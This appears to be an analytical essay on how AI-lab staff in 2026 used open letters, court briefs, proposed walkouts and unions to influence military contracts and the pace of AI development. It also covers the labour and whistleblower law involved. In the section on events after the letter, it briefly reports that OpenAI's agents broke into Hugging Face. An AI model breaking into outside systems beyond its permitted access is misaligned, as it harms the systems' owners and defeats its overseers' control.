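OpenAI had made no promise to Anthropic, so this was not strictly defection. Whether it kept Altman's promise to his staff depends on the contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause that allows use "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused. OpenAI relies on other safeguards. Its models run only in the cloud, so the military can't install them on a drone, and it runs automatic filters meant to detect forbidden uses. The Intercept (2026) objected that the company offered no proof that these limits would be respected.

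The Center for AI Safety interprets the contract as permitting autonomous "kill chains", which run from choosing a target to using lethal force (*AI Safety Newsletter #70*). This interpretation may conflict less with OpenAI's account than it seems to, because a model in a distant data centre can't steer a drone by itself but could help choose the target.

Anthropic lost a $200 million government contract because of its refusal, according to PC Gamer's *We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday*. The Pentagon also ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) attributes this order to the refusal too. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

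OpenAI gained a classified customer just as its main rival lost one. In response, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned. Altman admitted that the Pentagon deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". By 3 March OpenAI was renegotiating it to add an explicit ban on domestic surveillance of Americans (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

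The best evidence that outside pressure achieved something is that the new terms came close to meeting one of Anthropic's two demands. It is unknown how much the letter contributed, because the boycott, the press coverage and Anthropic's own stand all reached OpenAI in the same few days.

Solidarity was difficult in this dispute because the Pentagon needed only one willing supplier. Musk's xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms that week, so Google and OpenAI could not have kept every frontier lab out by refusing. Their refusal could still have denied the Pentagon the better models and made Anthropic harder to punish.

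### A court brief, and a second letter at Google

Hours after Anthropic sued in March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief in its support, signing in a personal capacity. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were still trading insults at the time, and Amodei had called Altman's public statements "straight up lies".

The brief argued that blacklisting a leading American lab would damage the whole US industry. Employees of rival labs could take this position more easily than the one in the letter, because their own company wouldn't have to give up a contract. It also protected their employers, since the government could have used the same label against any of them. It is unclear whether the brief influenced the court.

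The dispute reached Google in April, when hundreds of its AI researchers asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). About 600 employees had signed the request by the time news of a likely deal leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May, roughly half a percent of the workforce. At least one critic, the DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, also spoke out under his own name. He wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called the result "shameful".

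Google signed its contract anyway. The contract includes a statement that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this statement doesn't bind the Pentagon. Google must also adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought OpenAI's contract contained at least some guarantee against surveillance while Google's contained none, though he cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract.

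The terms therefore seem to have become looser as more companies signed. By the time Google signed, it could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar language. Google's deal also attracted less attention than OpenAI's, and some Google employees didn't know about the letter.

Google's staff had won a similar fight in 2018 over Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Thousands signed a petition against it, several people resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work, so the employees changed only who did it. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, says that Google later closed many of the internal mailing lists staff had used to organise, and that layoffs have since weakened their position.

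### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026, asks for much less. It requests only US support in building the tools for pacing automated AI research, and does not ask any company to slow down now.

The letter had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) gives 1,324 five days later, and the latest count is 1,386, so more than 80 percent of the signatories had signed before the letter was public. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI had helped organise it, and employees had passed it around inside the labs.

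Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes a count from the day of publication that divides the number of signatories from each company by the company's headcount on LinkedIn.

| | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| **OpenAI** | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The Google figure may include people who work outside DeepMind. A substantial number of Meta employees signed too, but xAI was conspicuously missing.

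Senior people were much more likely to sign than these shares suggest. The signatories included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, OpenAI's chief research officer, and DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

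For most employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, signing therefore meant agreeing publicly with their employer. Signing may have taken a little more courage at Google. The share of staff who signed was highest at Anthropic, the company whose chief executive had signed, but Anthropic also recruits people who worry about AI risk, so his example may have made little difference.

### What the signatories disagreed about

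Some signatories wanted to slow AI development, while others mainly wanted the ability to do so. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposes stopping and promised to fight any attempt to make a pause permanent. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought having no plan for one was negligent.

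They also disagreed about who should act. John Schulman wanted labs to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI thought democratic processes should decide the pace, and wanted labs to begin by being more open about what they are training. Ball would start with the United States and China. Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive, according to The Decoder.

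The wording was broad enough for all of them to sign. Nate Soares, who had also criticised Hassabis's proposal as too weak, complained that phrases such as "address emerging risks" could refer either to recent break-ins or to the end of humanity. He would have asked for the option to stop. Mowshowitz agrees that the text is milder than the danger warrants, but defends the choice because the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories. Staff face the same trade-off between strict terms and wide membership as the labs do.

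Robert O'Callahan, a signatory, believes that everyone he knows on the list was sincere, and rejects the idea that they wanted to hype their products or shut out competitors (O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*). But even if all 1,386 signatories were sincere, they may not support the same policy. If Washington proposed a specific limit on training, Carroll and Achiam might well disagree about it.

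### From the letter to September

Six and a half weeks later, Amodei published the essay that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed. The letter clearly influenced the essay's language, since Amodei took his title from the letter and linked to it when he stated his goal. But he gave two other reasons for changing his mind: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

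Altman said in September that pacing had recently been a major subject of discussion inside OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The letter may have prompted some of those discussions, but the break-in would have done so anyway. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training "partly in response to this". Here "this" could mean the letter or the wider alarm. Altman said that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause.

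Company leaders had made similar proposals before the employees' letter appeared. In June Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow down, and Altman and Hassabis had both called for an international watchdog, as Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Executives may have influenced staff at least as much as staff influenced executives.

Another possible cause is one researcher's resignation. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 7 September, five days before Amodei's essay, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead safety teams at Anthropic, publicly confirmed some of what he said. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits Coxon with helping to make safety a mainstream concern.

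The letter's request was to the US government, which has done little to meet it. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, but that month the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. A hotline could become one of the tools the signatories had in mind, but no public evidence links it to the letter.

### Influence or coincidence?

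| | Whom staff wanted to move | What they threatened | What followed | Evidence that staff caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, 2023** | Their own board | To leave together | Altman returned | Strong |
| **Right to Warn, 2024** | AI companies | Nothing | Companies and California met some demands | Weak |
| **Military letters, 2026** | Google and OpenAI | Nothing | Both signed, and OpenAI tightened its terms | Some for OpenAI's changes, none at Google |
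| **Pacing the Frontier, 2026** | The US government | Nothing | Labs endorsed pacing, but Washington set no limits | Weak, except for the wording |

How much a letter achieved depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the September endorsements had a 60 percent chance of happening without the July letter and a 75 percent chance with it. The letter would get about a fifth of the credit ((75 − 60)/75). If Altman had a 30 percent chance of returning without the staff's threat and a 95 percent chance with it, the threat would get about two thirds. These probabilities are guesses, but the large difference between the two results is plausible because the board was resisting in 2023, while the executives mostly agreed in 2026.

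A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, and that a letter aimed at US policy would probably fail. The April letter at Google is a counterexample to the first claim, since it was aimed at management and failed. Another commenter, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that public statements from credible people make it politically safer for officials to act. Such influence would be slow and hard to trace, so the lack of visible results by December doesn't rule it out.

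Wiblin, who wants more such pressure, thinks it works because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing and because the companies fear losing talent. Amodei's account of how rivals react when recruits turn them down supports the point about talent. But both men have a stake in the claim, and neither the letters to Google nor *Pacing the Frontier* threatened that anyone would leave.

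Internal emails or board minutes could show whether executives changed a decision because of a letter, but none have become public for the three later cases. Staff from different frontier labs also do not appear to have ever jointly threatened to resign or stop work, so it's unknown whether a threat like the one at OpenAI in 2023 would succeed across rival companies.

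## Why do staff sign letters more readily than they refuse work together?

Nearly 1,400 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but staff from several labs appear never to have jointly refused to work on a model. Employees risk less by signing, which explains part of the difference. But some would accept the risk of refusing if enough colleagues joined them, and they hold back because they can't be sure that anyone will.

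### How one hesitant person can stop a hundred

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, up to 99. The employee with a threshold of 0 refuses a task alone, and the employee with a threshold of 1 then refuses as well. Those two refusals are enough for the employee with a threshold of 2, and the process continues until all 100 have refused.

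If the employee whose threshold was 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first employee still refuses alone, but the other 99 keep working because each is waiting for at least two people to refuse. The two groups have almost identical views, yet an outsider would think that one was in revolt and the other had a single troublemaker. A failed walkout is therefore weak evidence that staff are content.

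The organisers of a letter can collect names in private and publish them together, as those of *Pacing the Frontier* mostly did, so that nobody has to go first in public. Someone who refuses work can't keep it private until others join, because their manager will soon notice.

### Agreement that nobody can see

People also misjudge one another's thresholds. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran describes how people hide opinions that are risky to express, which leads others to underestimate how common those opinions are. Suppose 60 of 100 employees would support a refusal if they thought most of their colleagues agreed, but only five say so openly. The other 55 hear only five supporters and keep quiet, which makes the five look more isolated.

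Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press but express fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. The Google and OpenAI employees who wrote the February letter on military AI wanted to make such views visible. They argued that the government's attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

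In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes finding allies inside the company. He posted in an internal discussion channel, urging the industry to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He noted their names and approached them privately about a petition to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, which gathered about 250 signatures within a day or two. Colleagues can react with a heart at almost no risk, and their reactions show an organiser whom to approach about a slightly riskier step.

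Revealing opinions can also discourage action. If an anonymous poll found that only 10 of the 100 employees supported a refusal, the five who had openly supported one might give up.

### What a refusal puts at risk

Lab employees own the shares they are given only once those shares vest, after a certain time. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He kept his shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. Anthropic's stock market listing in November made many of its employees millionaires, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. A listing may make leaving easier for long-serving staff, who can eventually sell the shares they own, but newer staff who left would still give up most of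 theirs.

Foreign employees may also lose their right to stay in the country. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* (2026), a proposal for a joint walkout, cites an estimate that about two thirds of the top AI talent in the United States studied elsewhere. Some of them are now citizens or permanent residents, but a worker on an H-1B visa has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job.

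Even staff who only protest can lose their jobs. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (2026).

A refusal also achieves less if someone or something else can do the work. If a fifth of a lab's researchers walk out, the lab loses 20 percent of its research output when people do all the research, but only 8 percent when AI systems can do 60 percent of it without them. Lovely argues that researchers will lose their bargaining power once AI can fully automate AI research, and should use it before then. In May he thought full automation was unlikely in 2026, but by autumn METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

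The number of people who refuse may matter less than who they are. Turner thought that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that its chief executive might listen to about ten people who were hard to replace.

### The same employee, three choices

In an example with made-up numbers, an employee wants their lab to delay a dangerous model. Leaving would cost them $2 million in unvested shares and $300,000 in lost earnings before they found comparable work. Signing a letter carries a 1 percent chance of retaliation that would cost them $1 million. They could also resign with 99 colleagues, who will go ahead only if this employee joins. There is then a 50 percent chance that the lab gives in and takes everyone back with their shares intact.

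| | Sign a letter | Resign alone | Resign with 99 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected cost to the employee** | $10,000 | $2.3 million | $1.15 million |
| **Increase in the chance of a delay** | 1 point | 5 points | 50 points |
| **What a delay must be worth to the employee** | $1 million | $46 million | $2.3 million |

The last row is the cost divided by the increase in the chance of a delay. An employee who would pay $5 million for a delay should sign the letter and join the group, but should not resign alone. So people who sign letters but stay in their jobs may be sincere and have no group to join.

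### Pledges that bind only when enough people join

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds nobody until enough people have made it. For example, some crowdfunding sites charge backers only if a project reaches its target. Agreements between companies or states can work the same way if they include a minimum-participation clause.

Suppose 60 of a lab's 100 researchers would each refuse a project if at least 40 others did. None of them will go first, though all 60 would keep refusing once they had begun. An assurance contract, a pledge that takes effect only once enough people sign, would let them start together if it required 41 signatures. Now suppose the first researcher needs 10 others to refuse, the second needs 11, and so on until the last needs 109. A pledge that required 50 signatures would attract only the 40 people who need 49 or fewer others. Every other target would fall short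 too. An assurance contract doesn't make people more willing to refuse, so it works only when enough of them already would if others joined.

The walkout proposal is an assurance contract in which AI researchers agree to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months, but only if at least N employees at each frontier lab sign. They could take leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. A survey would first ask researchers which values of N and K they would accept. The idea was partly inspired by biologists who voluntarily stopped working towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

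The requirement that every lab take part could easily prevent the pledge from taking effect. The proposal's initial list has seven labs, including xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. Chinese researchers would face closer government scrutiny and possibly consequences beyond losing their jobs. But leaving labs out is also risky. One commenter estimated in May that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were two to five months behind the leader, so they could catch up during a year-long halt at the other labs.

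*What if AI safety employees unionised*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that employees of a single company agree to resign together if it crosses certain red lines. These lines are hard to choose. If they cover minor matters, the employer won't believe that people would give up millions of dollars over them, but if they cover only disasters, the resignations may come too late. According to the post, the employer is also likely to look for ways to carry on without technically crossing a line.

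In 1998, the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a variant that pays signers if the pledge falls short of its target. This encourages people who fear wasting their effort. However, a payment of a few hundred dollars would hardly affect someone with $2.3 million at stake, and it could attract signatures from people who expect the pledge to fail.

### Secrecy and broken pledges

The organisers of a pledge have to prove that signatories are employees while hiding their names from employers. A work email address would prove employment, but the walkout proposal concludes that there is probably no risk-free way to verify one. It would publish only a total for each lab, without naming the labs, and let people withdraw if their circumstances changed. The LessWrong post suggests that a trusted third party could hold the names and tell the employer only how many people had signed. Another option is a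 system like Callisto, which was developed for reporting sexual assault and keeps each report encrypted until enough people have named the same person.

Employees considering a secret pledge now know that security staff may ask to see their phones. Before OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026, its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to an outside researcher to disappear, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI was investigating a suspected leak, not a plan to organise, and said it did not fire them for raising concerns. The three warned that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

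Signatories could also break their promise. In the example of 100 resignations, once the other 99 have left, the last employee can stay, keep the $2.3 million and probably get the delay anyway. The lab can also make staying more attractive. Lovely recounts that when DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google gave them and their staff higher salaries and more shares, and they stayed.

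Publishing signatories' names once the pledge takes effect would put their reputations at stake. Signatories could also pay the third party a deposit and lose it if they failed to act. Both measures would make the pledge more reliable but would also discourage people from signing it.

There is little evidence on how many people would keep such a pledge, but people do not always keep promises once they have to act on them. Dean signed a pledge in 2018 never to support killer robots. In 2026 he publicly backed Anthropic in court, but Turner, who left after Google signed its own military deal, doesn't think Dean used his influence to stop that deal. Dean may have objected in private. Turner also describes an AI ethics association that promised at its conference to poll members on supporting Anthropic but never did, although it had much less to lose than Google's staff.

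### A union at Google DeepMind

A union can provide some of what a one-off pledge lacks, such as officers, membership records and money to support strikers. In May 2026 Google DeepMind employees in Britain voted to unionise, a first at a frontier lab. The vote was 98 percent in favour, according to Creative Collaboration's *Google DeepMind workers vote to unionise after classified Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Turnout is a better measure of the union's strength, because a vote confined to people who already wanted a union could produce a similar figure.

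The union's demands included an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. If Google refused, staff were considering "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to improve its Gemini models significantly but keep making small updates so managers wouldn't notice. Secrecy would protect the strikers but weaken their bargaining position, since Google can't give in to a strike it doesn't know about. Announcing the strike without naming participants might work better.

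The Alphabet Workers Union, launched in the United States in 2021, is open to employees and contractors of Google's parent company. It can campaign, but it has not won the right to negotiate for Google's staff as a whole. Joint bargaining might make refusing work less risky. Commenters on *What if AI safety employees unionised* suggest contracts that protect shares during a strike, limit the grounds for dismissal and help staff with their visas. One commenter objects that unions fix the price of labour as cartels fix other prices, but US antitrust law has treated unions differently from cartels since 1914.

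### What the law protects

US labour law protects employees who act together over their own pay and working conditions, even without a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven workers who had walked out of a cold machine shop in Baltimore. Courts and the National Labor Relations Board have been less protective when staff complain about something else. In 1953 the Court let a broadcaster fire technicians whose leaflets attacked its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. In 2004 the Board ruled against two nurses who had phoned a state hotline about excessive heat in their nursing home. It found that the law did not cover their call, because they were worried about the patients and not about their own conditions.

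An AI researcher who thinks a model endangers the public may be in the same position as the nurses. The researcher could argue that an order to skip safety tests changes their own working conditions, but no US court appears to have settled this. A union would have similar trouble, because US law requires employers to bargain over pay, hours and other conditions of employment but not over business strategy.

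The law also excludes managers who shape company policy and supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, fire, discipline or direct others. Leading a team doesn't automatically make someone a supervisor, but these exclusions cover many of the senior people whose departure would hurt a lab most.

Even when employees have full protection, an employer that can't fire them for a lawful strike over pay or conditions can still hire permanent replacements, and need only put the strikers first in line for later openings. If employees turn up but refuse some of their tasks, the employer can generally fire them under US law. The safety-only option in the walkout proposal would therefore be legally riskier than a full walkout, although it sounds milder. The LessWrong post that discusses many of these obstacles is pessimistic about unions. Its author, who is not a lawyer, notes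 that the labour lawyer Matt Bruenig largely disagrees and made a union seem more feasible.

British law protects official industrial action only if the union has balloted its members and given the employer notice, so a secret research strike at DeepMind would not be protected. British workers also can't lawfully strike in sympathy with another company's staff. If a union wins recognition through the statutory process, the employer has to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays but not over ethics.

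Whistleblower law protects individuals who report dangers. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected reports of a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the developer has broken no law. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models may not be covered. British law protects a wider range of reports about threats to health and safety, including threats that break no law. U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers in 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

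These whistleblower laws protect employees who warn others, but none gives them a general right to refuse work on a dangerous model. This is one more reason why staff find it easier to speak out than to refuse work.

### Leave or stay?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving an organisation that is going wrong (exit) from trying to change it from within (voice). Exit can weaken voice if the people who care most leave first. He gave the example of Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad partly because the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries. But voice is stronger when managers believe people might leave.

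Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would lead to skipped steps. He objected mainly to the race itself, which better procedures at Anthropic would not have ended.

David Robinson left OpenAI in early October over how the company worked. He had led the writing of its safety reports and helped draft its Preparedness Framework. In an essay in The Atlantic, he criticised releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appeared. He argued that AI needs safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary.

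Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, urged others to follow in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He argues that the labs' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and that wanting to continue work he loved once led him to play down its dangers. He rejects each company's claim that it must win because its rivals would use AI less responsibly. Staff who leave could go to his non-profit LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design and had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. Bengio therefore has an interest in recruiting them, but LawZero also makes leaving a more practical choice.

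Bengio concedes that people inside the labs have information and resources that outsiders lack. They can also stop a rollout, as OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-6.1 Astra by raising concerns. Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, although he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He said publicly that the company was trying its best but had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, according to Financial Express' *I resigned from Anthropic* (2026).

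Staying in a job can also become an excuse for silence. James Thomson, who worked in the US government during the Vietnam War, described an "effectiveness trap", in which officials kept quiet about one decision to preserve their influence over the next. Coxon saw something similar among colleagues, who accepted that the race would continue and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. An employee could guard against this by writing down in advance what they would object to and what would make them leave.

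### Do exits thin the coalition inside?

Few people have left OpenAI and Anthropic with a public warning about safety. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026) counts Coxon's as the twelfth such departure since Anthropic's founding in 2021. The two companies together had about 16,000 staff in July 2026, so twelve departures hardly change the average opinion within them.

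Departures can matter much more in a small team. Suppose 12 members of a 20-person safety team would object to a rushed launch, and ten objections are enough to delay it. If six of the 12 leave and their replacements keep quiet, the team can no longer delay the launch. By early October, OpenAI had lost Robinson, head of safety Johannes Heidecke, and the three researchers it fired, according to Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds*. Those losses probably weakened internal pressure more than one would expect from their number.

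Safety staff who move to another lab strengthen the staff's voice there and weaken it at the lab they left. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, joined them in 2024. Such moves may partly explain why a larger share of staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Founding Anthropic also added a competitor to the race.

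Coxon's exit seems to have strengthened the voice of staff who stayed, in the short run. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and Hubinger and others inside Anthropic then spoke publicly. A later resignation may get less attention, and Robinson himself called such departures a cliché. Staff who are still inside could combine the strengths of exit and voice by credibly threatening to leave, but they would have to agree on what to demand.

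In November, worried staff disagreed about what to do. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

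Suppose 100 employees are worried. Forty want better safeguards, 35 want to keep new models internal, and 25 want training to stop. All of them could sign a letter saying current safeguards are inadequate. If a walkout needs 41 people, a demand to stop training would attract only 25. A demand to keep models internal would attract 35, plus any of the 25 who would accept it as second best. At least six of those 25 would have to agree, and some may think a model kept internal is more dangerous than one outsiders can test.
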